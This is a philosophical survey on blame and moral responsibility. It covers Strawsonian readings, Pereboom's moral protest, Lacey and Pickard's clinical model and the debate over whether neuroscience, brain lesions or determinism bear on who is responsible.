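McGeer, in *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism*, argues that Strawson held a view of this two-level kind. Consequentialists believe a choice is right if it promotes the good at least as well as any alternative. Indirect consequentialists add that people often do more good by not aiming at it. Friendship makes the world better, for example, but someone who helped her friends only after calculating the benefit to the world would be a poor friend.

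Such a person still needs a way to notice when loyalty is leading her astray. McGeer borrows Philip Pettit's suggestion that the person can rely on "red lights", or signs that something is out of the ordinary. She helps a friend move out of an apartment without a second thought, but if he asks for help moving a body, she stops to think.

According to McGeer, Strawson agrees with the optimist that the external rationale for blame is that it regulates behaviour. He agrees with the pessimist that blaming a particular person is justified by something about that person, namely a capacity to understand the demand and respond to it. When Ruth resents Daniel, she treats him as someone who can do better. He may argue with her, or apologise and be forgiven, and exchanges like these develop people's moral understanding. They wouldn't work nearly as well if Ruth were merely managing him. On this reading,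 the red lights are the familiar exemptions. If Daniel turned out to be delusional, Ruth would notice something wrong and stop treating him as a full participant.

Ruth can know that blame has this purpose and still blame sincerely, as long as she doesn't think any other means of achieving it would do. McGeer compares her to someone who argues with you to change your mind. His aim doesn't give him the right to change it with a hypnotic drug or a blow to your head.

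Miller defends a similar reading against Darwall, who calls the claim that social benefits are the wrong kind of reason for holding people responsible "Strawson's Point". Darwall cites the remark that such benefits are "not even the right sort of basis" for blame. Miller points out that the pessimist makes this remark in the lecture, and that Strawson ends by accepting a modified version of the optimist's view.

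Miller's main argument draws on Strawson's 1985 book *Skepticism and Naturalism*, which describes two standpoints. When we are involved with other people, they seem really to be blameworthy or admirable, and usefulness seems irrelevant. We can also detach ourselves for a while and see human actions as natural events, none of which deserves anything. Strawson denied that there is any further standpoint from which to decide which of these is correct. So on Miller's reading, the claim Darwall attributes to Strawson describes only how things look when we are involved.

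Miller's own theory is that while detached, we could ask which dispositions to feel guilt and resentment it would be best for people to have, and then try to acquire them. Nobody can feel guilty just by deciding that guilt would be useful. But an untroubled meat-eater might watch campaigners' films about farm animals until she began to feel guilty. She would then feel guilty because of the animals, which is the right kind of reason, even though she watched the films because she thought guilt would be useful.

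Miller is right about who makes the remark, and Strawson clearly thought that effects matter to some extent, but it is harder to show that Strawson was a consequentialist. He said that we may have good reason to change or drop practices that turn out not to work, but he meant practices that express the reactive attitudes, such as punishment, and not the attitudes themselves. Miller acknowledges going further than Strawson here.

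McGeer also relies on Strawson's remark about weighing the gains and losses to human life, but Strawson was discussing a choice he thought nobody has. She has a better case when she says that people who want to reform their practices need some standard for telling better from worse. Strawson allowed for reform but said little about what that standard is.

### Does blame make people better?

If blame is justified because it fosters moral agency, we need to find out whether it does. Jefferson accepts that if our present ways of blaming people turn out not to foster moral agency, we should abandon them where we can.

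Researchers would have to test whether blame makes people more sensitive to moral reasons, because fear alone could make them behave better. If Daniel has learned something from Ruth's anger, he should also be discreet about things nobody has told him off for repeating. The researchers would have to separate the effect of the anger from that of the explanations and penalties that often come with it. They would also have to compare blame with alternatives such as a calm conversation, which might do more good. Testing the practice as a whole would be harder still, because there is no known society without blame to compare with ours.

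The available evidence is much more limited. The studies of bias that Holroyd discusses give blame only mixed support. Lacey and Pickard (2012), in *From the Consulting Room to the Court Room?*, report research suggesting that a compassionate attitude helps psychiatric treatment, but they know of no independent research showing that a blaming attitude harms it.

They also cite evidence that restorative justice can reduce reoffending under certain conditions. It requires offenders to take responsibility for what they did, sometimes in conversation with the victim, and aims to bring them back into the community. This evidence supports the idea that people can change when others hold them to account. But it doesn't show whether anger helps or hinders that change, which is what anyone who wants to reform blame most needs to know.

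### Protest without desert

Derk Pereboom's reasons for changing the practice don't depend on this evidence. He thinks that nobody deserves blame, but he doesn't want people to stay silent about wrongdoing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would keep some familiar ways of blaming people in order to protect potential victims, reconcile people with each other and with the moral community, and improve a person's character. Pereboom now calls this kind of blame moral protest, and he has developed the programme with the philosopher Gregg Caruso.

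On this approach Ruth could tell Daniel that he treated her badly and that she won't accept it. She would be protecting herself and giving him a chance to understand and make up with her, without having to believe that he deserves to feel bad. Her purposes concern the future, as Schlick's did, but she protests *because of* what Daniel did, so she would have nothing to protest about if he turned out to have kept the secret.

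Pereboom and Caruso propose a model for dealing with dangerous offenders based on quarantine. Health authorities may confine someone with a dangerous infection who has done nothing to deserve it, but should restrict that person no more than necessary. Similarly, the state may detain a dangerous offender, but it owes him decent conditions and help in changing. Critics object that the comparison seems to justify detaining dangerous people who haven't committed a crime. Pereboom and Caruso can answer that the state should use the least restrictive means of protecting the public, but applying that rule still depends heavily on predictions of who is dangerous.

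History gives some reason to worry about this. After the Second World War, as Lacey and Pickard describe, many officials in Britain and the United States came to see crime as a symptom to be treated. Courts passed more open-ended sentences based on predictions of dangerousness, and officials had wide discretion over when to release people. Revulsion at this helped revive the idea that offenders should get what they deserve and no more. This principle proved a weak limit too, since sentences in both countries then became more severe, though Lacey and Pickard don't claim that the revival caused this. Sweden adopted similar ideas without a significant increase in punishment.

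Ruth's protest fits neither the reactive attitudes nor the objective attitude as Strawson described them. She argues with Daniel in earnest and wants an answer, but she doesn't resent him. If people can live like this and remain friends, Strawson was wrong to think that ordinary relationships require resentment. But Pereboom hasn't shown that most people could live this way. Detaining someone because he is dangerous is much closer to the objective attitude, even if the staff reason with him afterwards.

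Strawson allowed people to modify practices that don't work. Pereboom would give up the claim that people deserve blame, even if blame worked perfectly. He can still call this a revision from within the practice if he, rather than Wallace, is right about why we already exempt some people from blame.

### Responsibility without blame in the clinic

The legal scholar Nicola Lacey and the philosopher Hanna Pickard start from psychiatric treatment rather than an argument about free will. They discuss what they call disorders of agency, such as addictions and some personality disorders, whose symptoms include actions. A patient may take drugs, harm herself or attack others. She can't recover unless she acts differently, so clinicians have to presume she has at least some choice and control.

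They also ask her to answer for her conduct. In motivational interviewing, the clinician encourages her to notice how her behaviour is harming her. In group therapy, other patients may tell her how it affects them. Therapeutic communities, including one in Grendon prison in England, go further and make agreements with their members in advance. Someone who breaks a rule has to explain why and plan how to avoid doing it again, and she may lose privileges or have to leave the group for a time.

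Clinicians try to do all this with concern and respect, and without hostility. Lacey and Pickard therefore distinguish two kinds of blame. *Detached blame* is the judgement that someone is blameworthy, which clinicians do make. *Affective blame*, which they try to avoid, is a hostile response, such as resentment or contempt, that people often feel entitled to because of what the other person did. Knowing their patients' histories, which often include abuse or neglect, helps clinicians avoid hostility because they can see a patient as someone who has suffered harm as well as caused it. If a patient says she feels blamed, they are supposed to examine their own behaviour and not simply tell her she is mistaken.

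Lacey and Pickard argue that this would be close to incoherent if holding someone responsible were the same as resenting them or thinking they merit resentment. That counts against Strawson's statement that making a demand is being prone to such attitudes. He could answer that clinicians are still prone to resentment but have learned to restrain it, and Lacey and Pickard admit that clinicians sometimes fail to restrain it. But a clinician who doesn't feel hostile on a particular day is surely still making a demand. She also isn't taking a wholly objective attitude, since she reasons with the patient and expects a reply. Unlike the psychoanalyst in Strawson's lecture, these clinicians hold patients responsible as part of the treatment.

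Clinical practice also reveals a gap in McGeer's account. A patient with borderline personality disorder may fully understand a rebuke and still take it so badly that she abandons treatment or hurts herself. Lacey and Pickard think this likely, though they say that nobody has properly tested it. Since she understands the demand, no exemption applies that would signal that blame should be withheld. Clinicians have to learn from experience that blame can harm someone who is a proper target of it by the ordinary rules.

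### From the clinic to the courts

Lacey and Pickard report that 64% of male and 50% of female offenders have a personality disorder, so many of the people courts sentence might also be patients. Under their proposal, courts would still have to find that an offender knew what he was doing and had enough control over it before convicting him. They would still impose serious consequences in proportion to his blameworthiness, but courts and prisons would try to do this without contempt or lasting stigma. Lacey and Pickard accept for the sake of argument that only blameworthy people should be punished, but deny that punishment must therefore be hostile. Unlike Pereboom, they can therefore keep desert as a limit on what the state may do.

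Some of Lacey and Pickard's suggestions concern sentencing. In England and Wales, victims could describe the harm they had suffered but could not express blame or ask for a particular sentence, whereas many American courts allowed both. Lacey and Pickard prefer the English rule, and they want judges to pay attention to offenders' histories. They also criticise prisons that call people by numbers instead of names, and recommend more work, education and therapy, as in many Nordic prisons. Under British law at the time, a prison sentence of more than two and a half years stayed on a person's record for life. They compare this permanent record to branding.

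Lacey and Pickard give a moral reason for these changes as well as a practical one. Many offenders suffered serious harm as children, and a society that failed to protect them may have lost some of its standing to condemn them. Lacey and Pickard don't think this removes the offenders' responsibility, or society's right to hold them to account.

As Lacey and Pickard acknowledge, a court can't simply copy a clinic, because it also has duties to victims and the public. When a therapist suspends a patient from a group, she does it to help the patient recover. A judge who sentences in proportion to guilt may be doing nothing for the offender's good, even if he speaks politely. It would also be wrong to expect victims to feel as clinicians do. Lacey and Pickard recognise that a victim may appropriately blame someone when a lawyer in the same case should not. And if Ruth responded to Daniel's betrayal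 with professional patience, he might reasonably feel that she had stopped treating him as a friend.

Lacey and Pickard's proposal therefore leaves most of the participant attitude in place. They ask people in certain roles to control their hostility, and institutions not to encourage it. Strawson allowed this sort of revision, but the practical part of their case depends on evidence that is still limited. If researchers found that some patients did better with an openly angry clinician, Lacey and Pickard would have to reconsider their advice to clinicians, though they could still object to a society that neglects children and then despises them as adults.

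## Is responsibility a fact about the brain?

Even if courts adopted Lacey and Pickard's proposal, they would still have to find that an offender had enough control over the act before convicting him. Defence lawyers sometimes offer brain scans as evidence that he lacked this control. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga thinks this is usually a mistake. In his view, responsibility exists only between people, so no scan could show that someone has it or lacks it.

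### Brains, cars and traffic

Gazzaniga accepts that the brain is a machine that runs automatically, but he doesn't conclude that nobody is guilty. In Big Think's *Brains Are Automatic, But People Are Free*, which takes its title from his slogan, he compares brains with cars. Someone could know exactly how every part of a car works and still be unprepared for traffic, which arises only when many cars interact. In *Facts, Fictions and the Future of Neuroethics*, he writes that a neuroscientist can no more speak of a brain's guilt than a watchmaker can blame a clock. He argues that responsibility is "simply absent from the neuroscientific description of human behavior" and arises when people treat each other as beings who reason about what to do. In an American Scientist interview, which Morris reproduces in *An interview with Michael Gazzaniga*, he said that there would be no concept of personal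 responsibility if there were only one person in the world.

Gazzaniga is a compatibilist, meaning he thinks an action can be both free and caused. *The Responsible Brain*, a critical commentary on his work, quotes a passage from his book *The Ethical Brain* (2005) in which he follows the British philosopher A. J. Ayer. On Ayer's view, an action is free if it comes from the person's own desires and decisions without compulsion or constraint, whatever caused those desires.

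Gazzaniga applied his view to a real case in Time's *Was Jared Loughner In Control of His Actions?* In January 2011 Loughner wounded the congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords in Tucson, Arizona, and killed six people. Doctors later diagnosed him with schizophrenia. Gazzaniga points out that Loughner had bought the gun weeks earlier, paid for his taxi and waited for the change, and asked his friends in an online post not to be angry with him. Gazzaniga argues that people who live together have a kind of contract to follow certain rules, and that someone with an abnormal brain may still be able to follow them, as people with schizophrenia do when they pay cashiers and drive on the correct side of the road.

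Two arguments about responsibility support different conclusions. The first is about levels of explanation. Neuroscientists describe cells and circuits, and "responsible" doesn't describe anything at that level, just as no part of a car is a traffic jam. The second is that people expect each other to follow rules and nearly everyone can follow them, so nearly everyone is answerable for breaking them.

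The argument about levels counts against looking for a responsibility area in the brain, but it doesn't show that facts about brains make no difference to who is responsible. A lorry with a seized engine can cause a traffic jam, and a mechanic can tell the police that a driver's brakes had failed. Another of Gazzaniga's comparisons, in *The Ethical Brain*, has the same weakness. An optometrist can measure how well someone sees, and society decides how well a school bus driver has to see. But once society has set that standard, whether a particular driver meets it depends on her eyes.

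The argument about rules needs a factual premise, that this person could have followed the rule he broke. "Schizophrenics stop at red lights," Gazzaniga told American Scientist, but a man who stops at red lights may believe that his neighbour is poisoning him, and attack the neighbour in what he takes to be self-defence. He knows the rule against assault but thinks his case is an exception. Fischer and Ravizza's claim that someone who can react to one reason can react to any doesn't help Gazzaniga here, because they also require that a person be able to recognise the reasons. The deluded man can't see that he has no cause to defend himself.

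Gazzaniga also argues that people with schizophrenia are no more violent than the general population, especially when they take their medication, so the illness can't be an excuse for violence. That conclusion doesn't follow from an average, because the illness might explain one man's attack even if it makes many others withdrawn and less likely to attack anyone.

### What Churchland conceded and what she didn't

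The philosopher Patricia Churchland, who works on the connections between neuroscience and ethics, reviewed *The Ethical Brain* for American Scientist (2005). She grants that knowledge of the brain can't replace knowledge of the law and of a community's standards, and so can't *settle* whether someone is responsible. She objects to the stronger claim that it isn't even *relevant*. Her argument is roughly this:

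1. People decide who is responsible partly by asking who was able to learn social norms and act on them.
2. These abilities depend on the individual's brain.
3. So evidence about an individual's brain can bear on whether that person is responsible.

We exempt people with severe dementia because their brains differ in an important way from healthy ones. Gazzaniga wrote that in neuroscientific terms nobody is more or less responsible than anyone else. Churchland takes this to imply that there is no relevant factual difference between someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder and someone who can resist an impulse, and she finds that hard to believe.

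*The Responsible Brain* also accuses Gazzaniga of inconsistency. The account of freedom he takes from Ayer makes an exception for people whose disorders constrain them, yet he has said that he never believed in the insanity defence. He is more accommodating in a lecture whose abstract appears in the University of Edinburgh's *We are the Law* (2024), where he wants the law to preserve personal responsibility but cautiously update other legal ideas when neuroscience offers compelling evidence. If he means this, he and Churchland disagree mostly about how often the evidence is good enough.

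Churchland's reply doesn't refute the explanatory claim, but it blocks the inference from "responsibility is social" to "no finding about the brain could matter". People may be responsible only because there is a practice of blaming and excusing, and that practice may include asking about self-control, which depends on the brain. Even those who think that self-control also depends on other people can accept her second premise, since they don't deny that it depends on the brain.

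But her argument offers courts less help than it may seem to. One of her examples is that the prefrontal cortex matures late, which almost certainly explains why children are worse at foreseeing consequences and resisting temptation. Parents knew that children were impulsive long before anyone measured a prefrontal cortex, though. A scan helps us judge a particular person only if it reveals something we couldn't learn as reliably from their behavior.

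### The schoolteacher with a tumour

The case Churchland uses against Gazzaniga comes from a 2003 report by the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow. According to CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*, their patient was a 40-year-old schoolteacher in Virginia who remembered no abnormal sexual urges for most of his life. In 2000 he began collecting pornography, much of it showing children and adolescents. He made advances to his young stepdaughter, his wife called the police, and a court convicted him. He failed a treatment programme for sexual addiction because he kept asking for sexual favours.

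The day before his sentencing he went to hospital with a headache. He was thinking of suicide, feared that he would rape his landlady, and propositioned the nurses. According to *From Neuroscience to Law*, he also had trouble with his balance and seemed unconcerned that he had urinated on himself. A scan showed a tumour, about the size of an egg, displacing part of his right frontal lobe. After surgeons removed it his behaviour improved, he completed another programme, and he went home to his family. About a year later the headaches returned and he began secretly collecting pornography again. The tumour had grown back, and after surgeons operated again the urges subsided.

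Churchland thinks there was little point in punishing him as long as he stayed free of the tumour, because punishment would make no sense as a deterrent or as retribution for conduct alien to his character. Gazzaniga could answer that the man knew the rules, and Swerdlow agreed that he knew what he was doing was wrong. He also hid the pornography the second time, so he still cared what others would think and could act on that concern.

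Churchland emphasises that the tumour had invaded the area of the hypothalamus, which regulates sexual drive. But a new desire doesn't excuse anyone by itself, since people can be blamed for giving in to desires that surprise them. Burns thought the tumour might have released urges that were already there, though he said nobody could tell. The stronger ground for leniency is that the man had lost much of his ability to stop himself. Burns described him in hospital as "totally unable to control his impulses", and he propositioned nurses while awaiting sentence for a sexual offence, which suggests he wasn't weighing his own interests. Joyal (2023), in *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, reviewed 64 cases in which sexual offending against children followed brain damage or disease. He argues that such cases seem to involve general impulsivity or heightened sexuality more than a real change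 in what attracts the person.

The scan alone would not have shown that the tumour caused the man's behaviour. Patrick Kelly, who chaired neurosurgery at New York University Medical Center, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by CBS News, that he had never seen a tumour turn anyone into a paedophile. The case is persuasive because the behaviour appeared and disappeared twice, each time along with the tumour, so the doctors needed a history of what the man did as well as scans. That history may also count against him, because by the second episode he had reason to suspect what the urges meant and might have told his doctors about them sooner, even if he couldn't suppress them.

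### Mapping the lesions

A single case can't show which kinds of damage matter. Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, collected 17 published cases of people who began to behave criminally after a brain lesion (an area of damage, such as from a stroke or tumour). No region was damaged in all 17. The researchers then used scans of healthy people to find which regions normally work together with each damaged area. All 17 damaged areas were connected to one network, which includes regions involved in moral judgement, weighing rewards and understanding other minds. They found the same pattern in 23 further cases where it was less certain that the lesion came before the crimes.

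*White matter disconnection in acquired criminality* (2025), a later study by Kletenik, Filley and colleagues, including Churchland, compared 17 people who had offended after brain damage with about 700 whose damage had caused other symptoms, such as memory loss. The structure most often damaged in the offenders was the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that links a region involved in emotion with one involved in decisions. The study shares two researchers with the 2018 study and, like it, relies on published cases, so it isn't a fully independent check.

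Other results are less consistent. *The origins of evil* re-examined the 17 lesions from 2018 using scans of people performing tasks, and found only weak overlap between the resulting maps. Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, studied 61 lesions that seemed to have made people aggressive. They found two networks instead of one, and most of the patients who had committed crimes belonged to a group whose damage suggested a loss of inhibition. The 2018 network, by contrast, did not include regions for cognitive control. The two findings can't easily both be complete. The difference matters for blame because failing to see why an act is wrong is a different incapacity from failing to hold back from it.

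There is also a dispute about the method. van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, show that the procedure comes down to simple arithmetic:

map = sum of the rows of (M × C).

M is a table with a row for each patient, marking the regions that the lesion damaged. C is a fixed table of how strongly each region of a healthy brain is connected with every other. Each lesion therefore picks out rows of C, and the map adds them up. If the lesions are scattered widely enough, the total approaches the sum of all the rows, which shows only how well connected each region is in general. When the researchers shuffled lesions at random around the brain, they often got nearly the same map. On average, each of 102 published maps overlapped strongly with 24 of the others, although the conditions ranged from migraine to schizophrenia.

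Michael Fox, who helped to develop the method and worked on both studies of criminal behaviour, rejects this conclusion. Voyles Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that Fox and Shan Siddiqi say comparing a condition's map with those for other conditions shows what is specific to that condition. The 2018 study made such a comparison, with lesions that cause four other syndromes. Van den Heuvel doubts that further testing can rescue a method that always uses the same table. František Váša, a researcher at King's College London, thinks the truth lies somewhere between these two views.

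Even a perfect map would not tell a court how likely brain damage is to lead to crime, because these researchers began with people who had offended and looked back at the damage. To estimate that likelihood, they would have to begin with people who have the damage and see how many offend. Scientific American's *How Responsible are Killers with Brain Damage?* notes that nearly 700,000 people in the United States are living with brain tumours, while known cases of lesions leading to crime number in the dozens. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that doctors also rarely write up a patient whose lesion had no effect on behaviour. Fox told the Harvard Gazette, in *Harvard researchers intrigued by possible link between brain lesions, criminal behavior* (2017), that the predictive value of the approach was not yet known.

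### A gene and a bad childhood

Churchland's other example is a gene for the enzyme monoamine oxidase A (MAOA), which breaks down several of the brain's chemical messengers. A New Zealand study followed boys from early childhood to about age 26. In Churchland's summary, about 85% of severely maltreated boys with a low-activity version of the gene met the criteria for conduct disorder, a pattern of seriously antisocial behaviour in adolescence. The figure was about 42% among severely maltreated boys with the other version, and about 22% among boys with the low-activity version who had not been maltreated. She called the findings preliminary, but thought they suggested that maltreated boys with the low-activity version were less able to acquire social norms and act on them.

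Later studies only partly supported the finding. In 2014 Amy Byrd and Stephen Manuck pooled the results of 27 studies and found that maltreatment predicted antisocial behaviour more strongly in men with the low-activity version, but found no such pattern in women. In the same year Brett Haberstick and colleagues looked for the effect in a large sample of American men and didn't find it. The low-activity version is also common, so having it can hardly exempt anyone from responsibility.

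Even if the original percentages were exactly right, they would describe only how often boys in each group behaved badly, and a boy may behave badly although he is able to do better. Churchland's conclusion about ability is a reasonable hypothesis, but testing it would require finding out whether these boys respond to the same reasons as other boys. In any case, the gene made much less difference to boys who had not been mistreated.

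### Two bookkeepers

An invented example shows how a scan and a person's conduct can be used together as evidence. Owen and Paul keep the accounts of two charities, and each has stolen £5,000. Both had a bad fall last year, and their scans show the same damage to the same part of the frontal lobe.

Owen takes money only in weeks when the treasurer is away, and he alters the books afterwards. He never touches a fund for a sick child, because he thinks that would be going too far. Paul was scrupulous until his fall. Now he takes notes from the cash box while his colleagues watch, and gives half of them to strangers. When his wife explains how he is harming the charity, he weeps and promises to stop, but he does it again that afternoon. In a card game at the clinic he can say which pack is losing him money, but he keeps choosing from it.

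Owen responds to reasons, including a moral one. Paul can state the reasons, but they have almost no effect on what he does. Since the scans are identical, they can't be what tells the two men apart. That doesn't make them useless, as some made-up figures show. Suppose that one in 1,000 people accused of theft has lost the ability to act on reasons, but one in ten of those with this sort of damage has. Suppose also that, with or without the damage, 60% of people who have lost the ability behave like Paul, and so do 1% of those who still have it. For Owen's behaviour the figures are 2% and 10%. The chance that each man has lost the ability is then:

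| | Conduct alone | Conduct and scan |
|---|---|---|
| Paul | about 6% | about 87% |
| Owen | about 0.02% | about 2% |

Without the scan, we would probably think Paul was reckless or putting on an act, but the scan gives us good reason to believe him. It changes the odds by the same factor in Owen's case, but his conduct is such strong evidence of control that he is still very likely to be responsible. "One in ten" is a placeholder for a figure nobody yet knows, which is why Fox's remark about predictive value is so important.

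Better scanners might one day reveal a sign in the brain that distinguishes Paul from Owen, but researchers could learn what it meant only by comparing scans with how people respond to reasons. The sign would therefore be evidence of responsibility only because of its link to conduct. Once researchers had established that link, a scan might still correct a mistaken impression of a particular man, much as an eye examination can expose someone who is pretending to be blind.

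A scan taken months later also can't directly show what Paul was thinking when he opened the cash box. Darby, Considine and Darby (2024) make this point about brain imaging in general in *Forensic Neurology and the Role of Neurologists in Forensic Evaluations*. They add that people with head injuries were often risk-takers before they were hurt, so offending that follows an injury may have other causes. Paul's earlier honesty is therefore an important part of his defence.

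Darby, Considine and Darby explain that patients with frontal damage may know that an act is wrong by society's standards and yet fail to feel this, or to take it into account when they act. Paul might therefore count as legally insane where the test is whether he himself appreciated that his act was wrong, but not where the test is whether he knew that society considers it wrong. Like Gazzaniga's optometrist, neurologists can describe what Paul is unable to do but can't tell a legislature which inabilities should excuse a person.

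### Brain evidence in court

Courts seldom ask whether a brain is responsible. According to *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* (May 2026), criminal justice systems mostly use scans to diagnose neurological conditions, which can help a court decide whether a defendant was insane or is fit to stand trial. In *Commonwealth v. Chism*, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided in 2025, a 14-year-old was charged with murder, rape and robbery. Stanford Law School's *Neuroimaging Evidence in Criminal Cases* (2026) describes how his lawyers argued that he was not criminally responsible, relying on a scan that showed size differences in certain brain structures consistent with schizophrenia. Such evidence can support a diagnosis, but a court still needs to know how the illness affected what the defendant understood and could control. *Under-Interpretation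 of Neuroimaging Data in Insanity Assessment* (2025) warns against making too little of scans, but the standard objections it lists include the lack of published studies validating them for detecting the incapacities that an insanity verdict requires.

Defendants more often use brain evidence to seek a lighter sentence. The law professor Deborah Denno has assembled over 9,000 American cases involving neuroscientific evidence, which includes psychological testing as well as scans. Denno (2025) reports that the defence introduces most of this evidence, mainly in mitigation. It doesn't reliably succeed. Genetic Literacy Project's *Our brains on trial* (2019) describes an earlier count by Nita Farahany, which found more than 2,800 judicial opinions between 2005 and 2015 in which defendants had relied on neuroscience. About 20% of those defendants got some favourable result, which could be as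 little as extra time to file papers.

Gazzaniga's argument is weaker about mitigation, which doesn't require a court to find that the defendant was unable to follow rules. A person can be able to follow a rule and still find it much harder than others do. Reason's *In Search of Free Will and Moral Responsibility* reports Gazzaniga's criticism of *Atkins v. Virginia*, the case in which the US Supreme Court ruled in 2002 against executing people with intellectual disabilities. Daryl Atkins had abducted a man, forced him to withdraw money and driven him to a deserted place before shooting him. Gazzaniga says that someone who can wait until nobody is watching can follow rules. That may show that Atkins was responsible, but the court had not denied this. It held that people with intellectual disabilities have a diminished ability to reason and control their urges, and that death was too severe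 a punishment for them.

The same evidence can also make a defendant look dangerous. If Paul's injury is permanent, he may deserve less blame than Owen, but he is more likely to steal again. Churchland separates custody from punishment, since society may need protection from someone it would be unfair to punish. Courts don't always separate the two. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Academic Chapter Examines the Use of Neuroscience Evidence in Brain Injury Cases* summarises a chapter that Denno published in 2026 on brain injury in six countries. In her American data, which cover 7,776 defendants between 1900 and 2020, prosecutors were no more likely to call a defendant a future danger when he had a brain injury. In Canada, where courts tend to presume that such injuries are permanent and suitable treatment is lacking, the evidence sometimes counted against defendants. In England and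 Wales, the prosecution introduces neuroscientific evidence more often than the defence does. Denno nevertheless concludes that the risk is too low to justify a defence lawyer withholding evidence of a brain injury, even one that looks untreatable.

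## Could neuroscience show that no one is responsible?

An injury like Paul's may excuse one thief, but every theft has causes in the thief's brain. Greene and Cohen (2004), in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, predicted that once people see this clearly, they will stop believing that anyone deserves punishment. If they are right that people should stop, the immunity claim is false in its general form.

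### Nothing and everything

The psychologists Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen agree with the legal scholar Stephen Morse that neuroscience poses no threat to criminal law as it stands. To be legally responsible, a person needs only a general capacity for rational choice, which means being able to pursue one's desires in light of one's beliefs. Neuroscientists have not shown that most people lack this capacity. Morse thinks that anyone who expects neuroscience to revolutionise the law is making the "fundamental psycholegal error" of treating causation as an excuse in itself. Every act has causes, and on his view a tumour excuses someone only if it makes them much less rational.

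Greene and Cohen think this is true of legal doctrine but not of the sense of justice on which the law relies for support. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Most people think that offenders should suffer mainly because they deserve it, and not because punishment has good effects.
2. People think this because they implicitly believe in a self that is separate from the brain and makes choices that nothing else causes.
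3. There is no such self.
4. Neuroscience will make this vivid even to people who don't care for philosophical arguments.
5. So people will stop believing in deserved punishment, and the law will change with them.

Greene and Cohen quote Jonathan Pincus, who studied the brains of violent criminals, as evidence that even experts think of the self as separate from the brain. Pincus compared the will to a composer and the brain to an orchestra, either of which could be at fault when a performance goes badly. Greene and Cohen reply that the brain is both composer and orchestra. But people can say "it was the tumour, not him" without believing in a separate self. People who say this about the Virginia schoolteacher may be contrasting the tumour with the values and self-control he had shown for most of his life.

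To show how neuroscience could change people's minds, Greene and Cohen imagine a film of your brain choosing between soup and salad. The neurons favouring soup are red, those favouring salad are blue, and you can watch the blue ones win. They suggest that jurors who had grown up with such films would see no point in asking whether a man who killed his wife in a jealous rage truly deserved to be punished.

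Experiments can test whether jurors would react like this, but it is less clear that they would be right to. If the blue neurons won because you remembered your doctor's advice, the film shows you acting for a reason.

Greene and Cohen's explanation of why people find such films unsettling also raises doubts. They think people have one mental system for understanding objects and another for understanding minds. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a film in which a big triangle bumps into a little circle, and most viewers can't help seeing a bully and a victim. A patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain described only moving shapes. According to Greene and Cohen, people think of a mind as something that causes without being caused, so when they look at a person as a physical system they no longer see a mind to blame. But people can fail to see a mind that is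 there, just as someone standing too close to a pointillist portrait sees only dots.

### Mr Puppet

Greene and Cohen also argue that people would be right to give up desert. In their thought experiment, a man called Mr Puppet commits a murder during a drug deal that goes wrong. At his trial, a scientist testifies that he designed Mr Puppet to turn out this way. He selected every gene, chose a mother who would let her baby cry for hours, and told relatives, teachers and friends exactly what to say to the boy. The plan had small errors, such as some angry letters that Mr Puppet wrote to his dead father earlier than intended, but the method has worked for 95% of the people the scientist has designed.

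Mr Puppet was rational when he killed, so he is fully responsible under the law. Greene and Cohen expect readers to find this unfair, because forces beyond his control did so much to produce the crime. But such forces produce everyone's actions. It hardly seems to matter that somebody arranged the forces in his case, so Greene and Cohen conclude that we are no freer than he is.

The story closely resembles Pereboom's case in which neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life, and compatibilists can give the same replies. McKenna would presumably say that Mr Puppet and the scientist are both responsible. Fileva and Tresan (2015) object in *Will Retributivism Die and Will Neuroscience Kill It?* that it begs the question to assume that anyone could fully control a person through genes and upbringing. They also point out that the story contains no evidence from neuroscience. It would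 have been just as persuasive before anyone had scanned a brain. *Free will beyond confusion* (Schleim, 2026) quotes the scientist Carl Vogt, who was already arguing in 1852 that there is no free will or responsibility because our thoughts depend on the state of our brains.

Greene and Cohen accept that neuroscience illustrates old arguments vividly but adds no new ones. Philosophers could therefore have used the Mr Puppet case to argue that nobody deserves punishment without drawing on neuroscience, and if that argument fails, observing his neurons won't fix it.

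They also have an answer to Strawson. Physicists have discovered that space is curved. People can't see it that way and don't need to when finding their way round a supermarket, but engineers planning a space flight can and should allow for the curvature. Similarly, people may be unable to stop resenting their friends, but legislators and jurors could set resentment aside when they decide what the criminal law should be or whether a defendant should die.

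Strawson could accept part of this, since he thought people can take the objective attitude for a while, especially as an aid to policy. But the comparison holds only if the detached view of people is the more accurate one. Physicists have measurements showing that space is curved, while Greene and Cohen have only the argument that determined actions can't deserve punishment, which compatibilists dispute.

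Fileva and Tresan also hope that people will give up retribution, but for a different reason. They think retribution survives because people care too little about prisoners. They compare its decline to that of racism, which they think has declined more because of growing compassion than because of biologists' findings about race.

### Sapolsky's longer history

The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky makes a broader case in his 2023 book *Determined*, working backwards from an act through its causes. Neurons fired a second before the act, and hormones over the previous hours affected how readily they fired. Stress in recent months, adolescence, childhood, life in the womb, genes and the culture of the person's ancestors all helped to shape the person's brain. Sapolsky thinks that asking only whether an offender intended the crime is like judging a film by its last few minutes, because it ignores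 where the intention came from. He challenges anyone who believes in free will to show him a neuron whose activity was independent of this history. Nobody can, so he concludes that no one deserves blame or praise, and he would deal with dangerous people by something like quarantine.

Compatibilists reply that responsibility doesn't require such a neuron. On Fischer's account, Daniel must respond to reasons, and a brain with a long history can do that. Sapolsky would answer that Daniel didn't choose how well his brain responds to reasons. This answer is close to Galen Strawson's regress and needs the same premise, that people are responsible for what they do only if they are responsible for how they are. Biologists can describe many of the steps in the brain's history, but their descriptions don't support that premise.

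The geneticist Kevin Mitchell disputes the science too. In *Free Agents*, also published in 2023, he argues that physical laws leave the future partly open and that evolution has produced organisms that can decide some of what happens for their own reasons.

Sapolsky's evidence better supports Levy's point about poverty and self-control, which is a reason to be lenient towards some offenders but not to excuse everyone.

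### What would the findings have to show?

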